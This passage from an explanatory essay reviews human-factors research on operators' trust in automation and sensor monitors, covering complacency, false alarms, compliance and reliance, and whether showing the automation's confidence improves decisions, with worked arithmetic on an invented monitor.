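If successes and failures have equal weight, it takes four successes for trust to rise back above its level before the failure. If failures count double, one failure cancels the trust gained from all five successes. When the automation is right 90 per cent of the time, trust eventually settles around 0.90 with equal weights. It settles around 0.82 when failures count double, so the operator permanently underrates the automation.

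Trust also depends on the kind of failure. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. For example, a pilot can correct for an airspeed display that always reads five knots low more easily than for one that is sometimes five knots out in either direction.

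The rule has a worse problem when the automation is a sensor monitor, because the rule depends on an outcome that the operator often cannot see. If two sensors freeze at the same value and no alert comes, the flight looks normal, so the operator counts the silence as another success and trusts the monitor more during the fault.

### When reliability changes

The rule predicts that trust will rise and fall with reliability. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested this in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Over 300 trials, participants identified the dominant colour with a recommendation from an automated aid. For one group, the aid's accuracy fell from 100 to 50 per cent, and trust started high and fell, as expected. For another, accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent, but trust still fell. Trust increased only in a further group, for whom accuracy rose from 70 to 100 per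 cent.

The updating rule cannot easily explain the second group's trust. It might have dipped at first, but it should have recovered once the aid was nearly always right, even with failures weighted double. Perhaps people who had stopped trusting the aid no longer noticed whether it was right. Whatever the reason, Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should not start using automation until it is reliable enough. Lee and See describe a similar earlier result from Fox and Boehm-Davis, who found that trust held up better when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and improved.

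A good start is a sensible aim for a manufacturer introducing a new monitor, but it may also preserve operators' trust years later, when that trust is no longer justified. A voting monitor that has worked for years in clear air can become much less reliable within minutes in severe icing, faster than slow-changing trust can adjust.

### Trust against self-confidence

Operators who doubt the automation may still use it if they doubt their own ability more. Lee and Moray found that operators in the pasteurisation plant tended to choose manual control when their confidence in their own ability exceeded their trust in the automation, and automatic control when the reverse was true.

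The operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances impaired their ability to control the plant by hand, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. A rule that simply compares trust with self-confidence therefore seems to leave out a reluctance to give up control, unless the operators' self-confidence was very slow to fall.

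Small initial differences in self-confidence can also grow into larger differences in trust. Suppose two operators both begin with trust of 0.5, but one has self-confidence of 0.45 and the other 0.55. The less confident operator uses the automation, sees it succeed five times, and ends with trust of 0.84. The more confident one works by hand, never sees the automation perform, and stays at 0.5. Lee and See describe this loop as a reason people drift towards using automation all the time or not at all. The effect is strongest for automation that acts, such as a pump controller, because nobody can watch it work while it is switched off. An operator who ignores a sensor monitor can still see its reports, and so may come to trust it.

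Self-confidence is not a very good guide to ability. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, which Lee and See also review, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The errors may have been more obvious to drivers who knew the streets, but those drivers also needed the aid less.

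More recent work supports the idea that operators weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves, with some complications. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran a simulated warehouse task in which higher trust and lower self-confidence went with more use of the automation. Making the task harder had no effect on use, but it had not changed people's self-confidence either. Another experiment, on detecting hostile ships, had four levels of difficulty, and use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In a third experiment, how heavy the workload felt also influenced whether people used the automation. Patton's review of earlier studies found only a weak correlation between trust and what people did.

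Operators might judge the automation's performance and their own more accurately if they were given a score. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how feedback affects operators' trust in the automation and confidence in themselves when the automation's reliability changes during use. The kind of feedback presumably matters a great deal, because a single score for the operator and the automation together would not show which of them had made the mistakes. Outside the laboratory, operators often don't get even that score. The Perth crew, for example, landed still believing that their stall warning had been false.

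### Why people check less

A monitor can be wrong without an operator ever deciding to believe it. The operator may just not be looking.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks in a simple flight simulation: keep a target centred with a joystick, manage fuel between tanks, and supervise automation that monitored four engine-style meters for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The malfunction cleared after ten seconds whether or not the participant had responded.

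For half the participants, the automation's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) or 9 of them (56.25 per cent) in every ten-minute block. For the others, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The participants with changing reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those with constant reliability continued to catch a low proportion. When the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

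Whether the constant automation was good or bad made no detectable difference to how well participants checked. They checked poorly even when it missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes. The researchers had expected consistency to matter because of a theory that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view until the device behaves differently, as it does when its reliability changes. Still, one would expect seven misses every ten minutes to change that view too.

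The fuller study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), tested 40 participants over four half-hour sessions. After about 20 minutes, they were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When they only had to watch the meters, however, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This makes boredom or blind faith a poor explanation for the missed failures. When participants also had to manage the joystick and the fuel, they gave their attention to those tasks, which always needed action.

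In a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, a questionnaire meant to measure a tendency towards complacency did not predict who would fail to check the automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, low scorers caught only 18.7 per cent of the failures, while the supposedly complacent high scorers caught 53.4 per cent. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, although they say the idea needs further investigation.

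An operator who checks poorly can still get a good overall result if the automation is reliable. Suppose an attentive operator catches 80 per cent of the malfunctions the automation misses, and an inattentive one catches a third. If the automation catches 14 of 16 malfunctions, the inattentive operator brings the total to about 14.7. If it catches 9, the attentive operator brings the total to 14.6, which is practically the same. But if the automation stops working altogether, the attentive operator still catches about 13 of the 16, and the inattentive one about 5.

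Researchers call this decline in checking complacency. A closely related idea, automation bias, is the tendency to use the automation's output instead of looking for other evidence. It includes missing a fault because no alert came and following a wrong alert when other instruments contradict it. Lee and See cite work by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues suggesting that very reliable automation makes other sources of information seem unnecessary. Operators who rarely check also notice fewer of the faults the monitor misses, so it seems more reliable than it is, which can lead them to keep checking rarely.

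### Is it rational to check less?

In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when the real fault may lie in "poor systems design". Parasuraman and colleagues quote a definition of complacency from the coding manual for NASA's aviation incident database, which includes an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition is difficult to apply because calling an assumption unjustified requires working out how often the operator should have checked.

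Moray later described monitoring that balances the drawbacks of looking against the chance of a failure. Figures from the 1992 experiment illustrate how this might work. A malfunction that the automation missed stayed visible for up to ten seconds. The better automation missed two every ten minutes, so a glance at a random moment had about a 3 per cent chance of finding one. The worse automation missed seven, so the chance was about 12 per cent. If catching one malfunction justifies 20 glances, a participant should check the worse automation and ignore the better. If it justifies 50 glances, both need checking, and if it justifies only 5, neither does.

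The experimenters did not set such a value. They told participants to supervise the automation but to focus on the other two tasks. The detection rates alone therefore cannot establish that the constant groups checked too little.

Yet it is hard to explain the whole result as rational. The changing automation only alternated between the same two reliability levels that the constant groups had. If checking was not worth the effort at either level, it was not worth the effort when the level alternated, and if it was worth it at both, the constant groups should have checked more. Unless participants who saw reliability change feared that it might fall even lower, consistency itself seems to have affected how much people checked.

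*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* partly supports each side. It compares people's monitoring in a similar flight simulation with a calculated optimum, which was the same at every level of reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. Perhaps they were still learning how to divide their attention.

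The distinction matters in accident investigations, where "complacency" is an easy finding to record and is hard to disprove. Aerossurance describes a review of accidents and near misses among British railway track workers, in which investigators had recorded "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of cases. A label used that often explains very little about any particular case. In a near miss at Bessacarr in 2015, the workers had walked along the line without incident earlier that day while trains were running, and expected to be able to do it again after lunch. They were adjusting their expectations to experience, much as in the trust rule, but had far too little experience to judge a rare danger.

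### Crying wolf

False alarms are the best-known cause of under-reliance. After enough of them, people respond late to the next alert or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the conflict alerts in some air traffic control systems may be false. Crews whose aircraft give false terrain warnings because of GPS spoofing are also tempted to ignore later warnings.

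The cry-wolf effect does not always occur. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer found that students doing a simulated production task only partly adjusted to how valid a warning was, and kept responding to warnings with no validity throughout the experiment. So someone who ignores a fairly good alert in one setting might obey a worthless one in another.

According to Meyer's analysis, operators should comply with alerts to the extent that alerts tend to be true, and rely on silence to the extent that silence tends to mean there is no fault. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance on silence.

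Wickens and Colcombe tested part of this with student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor inside a box with a joystick while a small display in the corner of the screen showed other aircraft. An alert warned them if another aircraft was going to come within three miles. In both of their experiments, the basic two-state alert was right in 60 cases out of 80, but they shifted the balance of its errors:

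| | Errors balanced | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 36 | 42 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| Correct silences | 24 | 18 |
| Alerts that were true | 78% | 72% |
| Silences that hid a conflict | 29% | 18% |

With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alerts but did better on the joystick task. They could ignore the traffic display when there was no alert, because the system now missed fewer conflicts. They also detected conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are somewhat justified in accepting extra false alarms to avoid misses.

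This is good evidence that the balance of errors matters, but it is a very mild test of the cry-wolf effect. Even in the condition with more false alarms, nearly three-quarters of the alerts were true. In the invented sensor monitor, with one fault in 1,000 checks, only 9 per cent of alerts were true. A pilot who tolerates one false alert in four may behave quite differently when ten out of eleven are false.

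Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, studied a task closer to sensor monitoring. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and checked the drone's system health. One group had no automated monitor for system health, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were right only 60 per cent of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The researchers also recorded where people looked, to see whether they checked the raw gauges when the monitor was silent. The results fitted the distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on silence.

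### Do false alarms damage both?

False alarms and misses do not always have separate effects. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In the version they published in 2007, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance on silence, while misses lowered only reliance on silence. Rice and McCarley reported the same pattern in 2011. If this pattern holds, a designer who accepts many false alarms to avoid misses may lose some of the benefit, because operators will start checking when the automation is silent too.

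A likely reason is that false alarms are hard to overlook, because the operator checks and finds nothing wrong. A miss produces no alarm, so an operator who is busy elsewhere may never find out about it. One very noticeable type of error could easily spoil an operator's opinion of the whole system.

Arithmetic may also explain part of the effect. If the balanced alert in the table gave ten more false alarms and still had ten misses, its correct silences would drop from 24 to 14, and the share of silences that hide a conflict would rise from 29 to 42 per cent. A perfectly rational operator would then check more. The share rises this much because conflicts were so common in the task. With one fault in 1,000 checks, ten extra false alarms would barely change the share. If the experiments that found damage to both used tasks with frequent faults, some of that damage might not occur with a real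 sensor monitor.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, however, the false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance on silence. The 88 participants did a flight task with alerting systems that were 90 or 60 per cent reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The safest reading is that false alarms consistently reduce compliance and sometimes also reduce reliance on silence.

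It is also unclear how far distrust spreads from one alert to another. Lee and See report that in the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in others that worked independently. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* sets out an opposing theory, argued for by Rice and others, that people treat several aids as one system, so a bad aid lowers trust in the ones near it. The Perth captain's dismissal of the windshear fault along with the stall warning fits this theory, but both messages depended on related air data, so some spread of doubt was reasonable. Lee and See suggest that how finely people divide their trust depends on their goals and the information available to them. Alerts that look and sound alike give people little basis for trusting some more than others.

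### Is a poor aid worse than none?

In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable leaves people worse off than no aid. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75 per cent, and add that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

In theory this should not happen, because an operator can always ignore a weak aid. The estimate therefore describes how people use poor aids. Operators give these aids too much weight, or save effort by letting the aid decide, especially when they are busy with something else.

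Designers should be very cautious about using 70 per cent as a standard for sensor monitors. If a sensor is faulty at one check in 1,000, a monitor that never gives an alert is right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless. The invented monitor is right only 99 per cent of the time, though it catches nearly every fault. Overall accuracy is informative in experiments where faults and healthy readings are about equally common, as conflicts and non-conflicts were for Wickens and Colcombe. When faults are rare, it mostly measures how often nothing was wrong.

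The threshold must also depend on how good the operator is without the aid. A monitor that is right 70 per cent of the time is of little use to an engineer who is right 90 per cent of the time, but it could help a drone operator who has no time to look at the gauges. Lee and See found experimental estimates of 90, 70 and 60 per cent for the reliability below which trust collapses, and concluded that this level depends heavily on the system and the setting.

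### From students to working crews

Many of these experiments used students or other volunteers, who learned a task in minutes and had nothing to lose, but the findings on complacency seem to hold for trained operators too. According to Lee and See, Parasuraman and colleagues repeated the work with highly experienced pilots in 1994, and Molloy and Parasuraman used infrequent faults in 1996, with the same results. Despite their experience, the pilots still missed failures when they had other tasks to do.

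Findings about trust and self-confidence transfer less directly from students to professional operators. Riley found in 1996 that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it more and relied on it more than students did, while the students had more confidence in themselves. Student experiments could therefore exaggerate how readily a professional crew would take over by hand.

The largest gap between the experiments and real operation is in how often malfunctions occur. Participants in the complacency experiment saw 96 malfunctions an hour, so they could learn from experience what the automation missed. A pilot might make 500 flights a year with the invented monitor, which checks one sensor once per flight. If that sensor has a fault on one flight in 1,000, the pilot will see about five false alarms a year and one true report every two years. The monitor will miss a fault about once in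 200 years.

Working pilots can therefore learn from experience that the monitor gives false alarms, so the laboratory findings on false alarms and compliance are fairly likely to apply to them, perhaps even more strongly. But almost no pilot can learn about the monitor's misses that way. Crews have to learn what its silence means from manuals, training and other people's accidents, and experiments in which participants discover the misses for themselves provide little evidence of how well crews learn from those sources.

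## Does it help when the automation says how sure it is?

Crews see too few faults to learn when a monitor is likely to be wrong, so some designers make each report show how likely it is to be wrong. Most monitors already calculate a score, such as the size of a residual, but use it only to decide whether to alert the crew. A confidence display shows more of that score, as a percentage, a bar or an alarm with several levels.

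In theory this should help a lot. The invented monitor gives 1,098 fault reports in 100,000 checks, and 99 of them are true. Suppose it labels a report "probable" when the score also passes a stricter cut-off, the one with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and "possible" when it does not:

| Report | True | False | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable fault | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Possible fault | 5 | 899 | 0.5% |

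With the loss still set at 1 unit for a needless action and 50 for an ignored fault, the crew should act at once on a probable fault but cross-check the airspeed against attitude and power before acting on a possible one. The 100 false reports of a probable fault add 100 units. Among the possible faults, the cross-check wrongly shows a mismatch for 4.5 per cent of the 899 false reports, which adds about 40 units, and misses a tenth of the 5 true ones, which adds about 25 on average. The total loss is about 165 units, against 545 for cross-checking all 1,098 reports without labels, and the crew makes 194 fewer checks. Most of the reduction comes from acting on probable faults without a cross-check, which would have missed a tenth of the true ones.

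The policy works only if operators check the possible faults. If they dismiss them all, the loss rises to about 350 units.

### Pilots in icing

The best evidence for confidence displays comes from a flight simulator study. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches with a neural network helping them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable this aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

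The pilots with updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. That may be the most useful result for sensor faults, where a crew can easily commit to a wrong diagnosis. A pilot who knows the advice was doubtful has a reason to try something else when the aircraft fails to recover.

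A common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. This is under-reliance, but it was a sensible rule in this experiment because the aid was right 89 per cent of the time at high confidence and only 25 per cent at low confidence. If a pilot is choosing between two responses, an aid that is merely unsure should be right about half the time. When it is right only a quarter of the time, the pilot does better by doing the opposite, and the designer could improve the aid by reversing its low-confidence advice. So part of the benefit of showing confidence may have come from a flaw that a well-designed monitor would not have.

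### Labels that changed decisions but not accuracy

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) gave 131 students 200 simulated missions each. In every mission, an automated adviser recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. The student had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The adviser was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 of the students, each recommendation also carried a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told these students, correctly, that "highly confident" recommendations were right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat confident" ones 60 per cent.

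The students with labels were no better at accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice than the students without them. They were no faster either, and they gave similar ratings for workload, trust and usability. Yet they clearly paid attention to the labels. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, without getting any better at telling the two apart. They also took longer to decide and found the work harder.

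Even an ideal student could not have gained much from the labels. The table below gives the best accuracy a person could reach with and without them, for an adviser like this one and for one like the icing aid. The figures are for a task with two possible answers, where high and low confidence are equally common. "Some evidence" means the person can tell right advice from wrong with a *d′* of 1.5.

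| Accuracy at high and low confidence | Person's own evidence | Best without labels | Best with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | None | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 90% and 60% | Some | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| 89% and 25% | None | 57.0% | 82.0% |
| 89% and 25% | Some | 77.7% | 86.5% |

Advice labelled 90 or 60 per cent is more likely to be right than wrong, so someone with no other evidence should accept all of it and can ignore the labels. Someone with some other evidence gains about two percentage points from the labels, and an experiment could easily miss an effect that small. The same person gains about nine points from the labels modelled on the icing aid. Tatasciore and colleagues also point to the 25 per cent figure as a likely reason the two experiments disagree.

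All the students did half their missions with a display of the adviser's reasoning. It showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each measure, with bar charts of the scores and symbols for the conditions the adviser had included. If the adviser had left out the rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. With this display, students were better at telling right advice from wrong, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the adviser more.

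However, the students improved by accepting more of the right advice. They rejected no more of the wrong advice than before, although the display contained the evidence against it, and they became more inclined to agree with the adviser in general. This would help an operator who is too sceptical of a monitor but would do little for one who is about to switch off the only good sensor.

Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt students to study the reasoning more closely, so that the two kinds of information would work better together than separately. They found no sign of this. Perhaps the students didn't need a prompt, since they had 25 seconds per mission and no other task.

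### Which percentage to show

An accurate confidence figure can still mislead. If a display showed the invented monitor's 99 per cent detection rate beside each report, an operator could easily mistake it for the chance that the report is true.

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of describing the reliability of an automated threat detector. The 60 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while looking for people in drone photographs with the detector's help. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second of a ten-second trial. One group knew how often the detector was right overall. Another knew its predictive values, meaning how often it was right when it gave an alert and how often it was right when it stayed silent. A third knew its hit rate, the share of threats it detected, and its correct-rejection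 rate, the share of scenes without a threat in which it stayed silent.

Every participant worked with a weaker and a stronger detector. The table gives the figures they saw and how often they relied on silence, neither checking the photographs nor reporting a threat:

| Figures shown | Weaker detector | Relied on silence | Stronger detector | Relied on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
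| Predictive values (alert, silence) | 54%, 92% | 84% | 78%, 97% | 91% |
| Hit rate, correct-rejection rate | 87%, 69% | 38% | 93%, 89% | 60% |

When the weaker detector stayed silent, there was no threat 92 per cent of the time. But participants who saw only that it stayed silent in 69 per cent of empty scenes could easily conclude that its silence was untrustworthy. To work out the 92 per cent figure, they would have had to apply Bayes' rule with a base rate they hadn't been given. The group given hit and correct-rejection rates checked too often and did worse with the joystick. Its total score with the weaker detector averaged 9.9 out of 15, compared with 11.0 for the group given predictive values and 10.6 for the group given overall success rates. The reliability figures made no significant difference to how accurately participants detected threats, how often they complied with alerts,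 or how much they said they trusted the detector.

Participants who can't tell which silences are wrong should check either all of them or none, depending on whether a check is worth making at that level of risk. Du and colleagues instead treat the predictive value as a target, so that if silence is right 92 per cent of the time, people should leave it unchecked 92 per cent of the time. That doesn't work as a general rule, because checking a random 8 per cent of silences will mostly find empty scenes. The total scores are better evidence, and they were about equally good with predictive values and with overall success. Every group saw figures, so the experiment cannot show that displaying one is better than displaying nothing.

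In an earlier study by Bagheri and Jamieson, which Du and colleagues review, participants did a multitask flight simulation like the one used in the complacency experiments. The researchers told them that the automation's hit rate was slightly under 100 per cent or slightly above 50 per cent. They seemed to do no better than uninformed participants in previous work.

Manufacturers can measure a monitor's hit rate on a test bench, which is presumably why it is the figure most often available. A predictive value also depends on the base rate of faults, so a display that showed a fixed predictive value would be wrong whenever the weather changed that rate.

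### Alarms with more than two levels

Graded alarms don't use numbers. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested them on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*). The students did subtraction problems to order chemicals while an automated system checked 100 containers of the finished product, 30 of which were faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, and they could not inspect it themselves.

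All three versions of the system gave 68 alerts. With the ordinary alarm, 43 per cent were true. The three-level version, which counts "OK" as a level, divided them into 16 red alarms that were 88 per cent accurate and 52 yellow warnings that were 29 per cent accurate. The four-level version added an amber warning that was 50 per cent accurate and left the yellow ones at 18 per cent. Because the students had no other evidence, their errors can be estimated from how many alerts of each colour they acted on:

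| System | Alerts acted on | Needless repairs (estimated) | Faults ignored after an alert (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Three levels | 28 of 68 | 10 | 12 |
| Four levels | 29 of 68 | 9 | 9 |

Students with graded alarms acted on every red alert and made significantly fewer wrong decisions because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of ignored faults did not differ significantly between the systems.

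Wiczorek and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people responded to about 70 per cent of ordinary alarms. When the alarm system had three levels, they responded to 99 per cent of the red alarms and 31 per cent of the yellow warnings. They also did better on the other task, unlike the 44 students.

These benefits are real, but they depend on how harmful each kind of error is. The 44 students lost two points for a needless repair and two for an ignored fault, so they were right to ignore a warning that was probably false. For an aircraft sensor, an ignored fault might be 50 times as harmful as a needless action, and an operator should then act on a warning that is 29 per cent likely to be true. If the people in the earlier experiment had as many alerts of each kind as the students, they would have ignored about 9 faults with ordinary alarms and 11 with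 graded ones. Counting a needless action as one unit of harm and an ignored fault as 50, their total loss would rise from roughly 470 units to 540, despite the fall in needless actions. People seem to treat a yellow warning as permission to ignore it, which is dangerous if the designers meant "check this".

It is also unclear whether the extra levels matter. Students whose alarm had four levels acted on most amber warnings but only one of the 34 yellow ones, so in effect they used the system as an ordinary alarm with a stricter cut-off. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that a two-level alarm with that cut-off might work just as well. In work on a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that using three-stage rather than two-stage alerts did not make up for the harm done by a lower alert threshold.

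### Numbers that people barely use

A precise figure should be more useful than a coloured label, because it preserves more of the monitor's score. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) tested this with images of blue and orange dots. Participants decided which colour was more common, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. The aid gave a colour and a rating, such as "Orange 2.14", in one experiment and only the colour in another.

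The rating indicated how likely the aid was to be right. A rating of 2.14 meant a probability of more than 99 per cent, while a rating of 0.20 meant only about 65 per cent. Participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how to convert ratings into probabilities. The aid raised their *d′* by 0.48 with the rating and by 0.55 without it, a negligible difference. In a new group that had the rating and also earned points for correct answers, the gain was 0.58.

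In all three experiments, people would have done better on average by following the aid every time, although the evidence for this was weaker in the third. They fell much further short of the best possible combination of their own judgement and the rating.

In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), the same researchers tested cues given as raw values, likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, verbal expressions, and a combination of words and graphics. Performance was similar with all of them and well below the ideal, so the fact that a raw value like "2.14" means nothing to most people doesn't seem to explain the poor performance.

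In some tasks, people follow the confidence an aid reports. In the study by Spain and Bliss, 41 students looked at a simulated radar image for one second and then saw how confident an aid was that it contained a target. With clear images, they reported a target in about 18 of 24 images at 75 per cent confidence, 13 at 50 per cent and 8 at 25 per cent. False alarms also rose with the aid's confidence, from 26 per cent of empty images at 25 per cent confidence to 63 per cent at 75 per cent. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias. Following the aid was partly good judgement, since three-quarters of the images labelled 75 per cent contained a target.

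The students' reaction to the aid's reputation is harder to defend. The researchers told some students that the aid was an advanced expert system and others that it was obsolete, although its figures were equally accurate for both groups. When the images were poor and the aid was 75 per cent confident, the students with the "expert" reported a target in about 20 of 24 images, against 18 for the others. A brand name or a persuasive briefing could presumably affect how a crew reads a confidence figure in the same way.

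### Cars that communicate doubt

Drivers have less time to interpret a number, and looking at a display takes their eyes off the road. *Feeling uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020) used a vibrating belt instead. The figures here come from an earlier version of the study, Driessen's thesis *Feeling Uncertain* (2019).

Fourteen people drove in a simulator wearing a belt with 16 small motors. When another vehicle was less than nine seconds from a collision, the belt vibrated on the side it was coming from, and the vibration grew stronger as the collision got closer. In a tunnel or in rain, the simulated sensors could identify the other vehicle's lane only within 33 metres. Beyond that distance, the belt either did not vibrate until the vehicle came closer, or swept the vibration back and forth across the directions of both lanes to show that the vehicle was somewhere among them.

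The main test was in thick fog, which also limited the drivers' view to 33 metres, about one second ahead at 120 kilometres an hour. As drivers came up behind slow vehicles, their shortest time to collision averaged 1.24 seconds when the belt stayed still until the lane was definite, 2.59 seconds with the sweeping signal, and 3.9 seconds when the sensors worked normally. The sweeping signal also made drivers look in their mirrors more when the other vehicle was behind them.

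Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a degraded sensor, and the effect is large for such a small study. But it did not compare a warning that expressed doubt with the same warning without doubt. Drivers with the sweeping signal learned about the slow vehicle earlier, which alone could explain the result. The experiment shows that vague information from a degraded sensor can be much better than no information, but it is weaker evidence on whether drivers benefit from knowing that the information is vague.

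Drivers found the sweeping signal more useful in fog than in rain that did not obscure their view, rating it 1.37 and 0.16 respectively on a scale from −2 to 2. One driver said it was impossible to tell whether the belt was meant to convey uncertainty. Another wanted the belt in their own car but would probably be tempted to drive faster, which could reduce the benefit.

In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, drivers saw bars showing how uncertain an automated car was. They took control sooner than drivers without the bars and trusted the automation less. Beller and colleagues used a simple symbol with human features to show uncertainty, and it increased trust and awareness of the situation. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) presents these results as contradictory.

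### Why trust rises in one study and falls in another

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the average effect of a confidence display on trust depends on what people believed beforehand and which confidence levels the experimenters chose to show. Low confidence should reduce trust among people who assumed the automation was reliable, and high confidence should raise it among people who doubted it. In the mission experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, high and low confidence were equally common and averaged 75 per cent, the adviser's true accuracy, so overall trust unsurprisingly stayed the same.

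In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 pedestrians in virtual reality crossed a street in front of a driverless car with a screen that showed its confidence in detecting them as either 90 or 20 per cent. Higher confidence led to more positive views of the car. The participants were pedestrians rather than operators, and the car stopped every time, so the number did not help them predict what it would do. Even so, a person who sees "20 per cent" on an approaching car should trust it less.

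A display may also raise trust just by making the automation seem open about its limits. In *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022), 66 volunteers guided a search-and-rescue robot whose recommendations were right 70 per cent of the time. They trusted the robot more when it gave its confidence, even though the experimenters had randomised the figure for each victim. The figures had no clear effect on how often volunteers followed the recommendations. By Wolff's description, however, the figures appeared only in the second of two missions, so practice could also have raised trust.

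For these reasons, a rise in trust is poor evidence that a confidence display works. Helldin's drivers may have been better calibrated, if they would soon have to intervene. McGuirl and Sarter used a more useful measure, because they asked pilots to estimate the aid's accuracy and could compare those estimates with its actual accuracy.

Research on car displays still often aims for higher trust. Colley and colleagues had 74 people rate displays in a simulated automated vehicle over three days, and an algorithm adjusted the design to improve their ratings of trust and perceived safety, among other things. The ratings improved, but none of the 16 features the algorithm could adjust showed how reliable the car's sensors were. Passengers who feel safer may have less reason to look up when a sensor fails.

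### When a confidence display helps

The experiments differ in how much accuracy varied with confidence, what else people could check, and how busy they were:

| Study | Accuracy at high and low confidence | Other evidence | Time and other tasks | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | 89%, 25% | The aircraft's response | Flying an approach | Fewer stalls |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 90%, 60% | All the mission data | 25 seconds, no other task | None overall |
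| Wiczorek and colleagues, three levels | 88%, 29% | None | 5 seconds, with arithmetic | Fewer needless repairs |
| Bartlett and McCarley (2017) | Varied continuously, 93% overall | The dots | No time limit, no other task | None |
| Krüger and colleagues | Correct but less precise | Nothing beyond 33 metres | Driving at speed | Earlier reactions |

Showing the automation's confidence helped most when low confidence meant that the advice was probably wrong, which makes sense because a label is useful only if it changes what the operator should do. In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment and in Wiczorek's, the advice was probably right when confidence was high and probably wrong when it was low. In Tatasciore's, it was probably right even when confidence was low. Bartlett and McCarley's result is harder to explain this way, because their aid's low ratings should have led people to rely more on their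 own eyes, and people had plenty to gain from doing so.

Workload also seems to matter. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in the studies where graded alarms helped, people had a second task. Someone with time to check everything doesn't need to know what to check first. In Du's experiment, where people had to leave one task to check the other, better figures improved performance on the joystick task but not threat detection. This suggests that confidence information mainly helps people divide their attention. That can't be the whole explanation, because Colcombe's participants also had a second task and graded alerts did not solve their problem.

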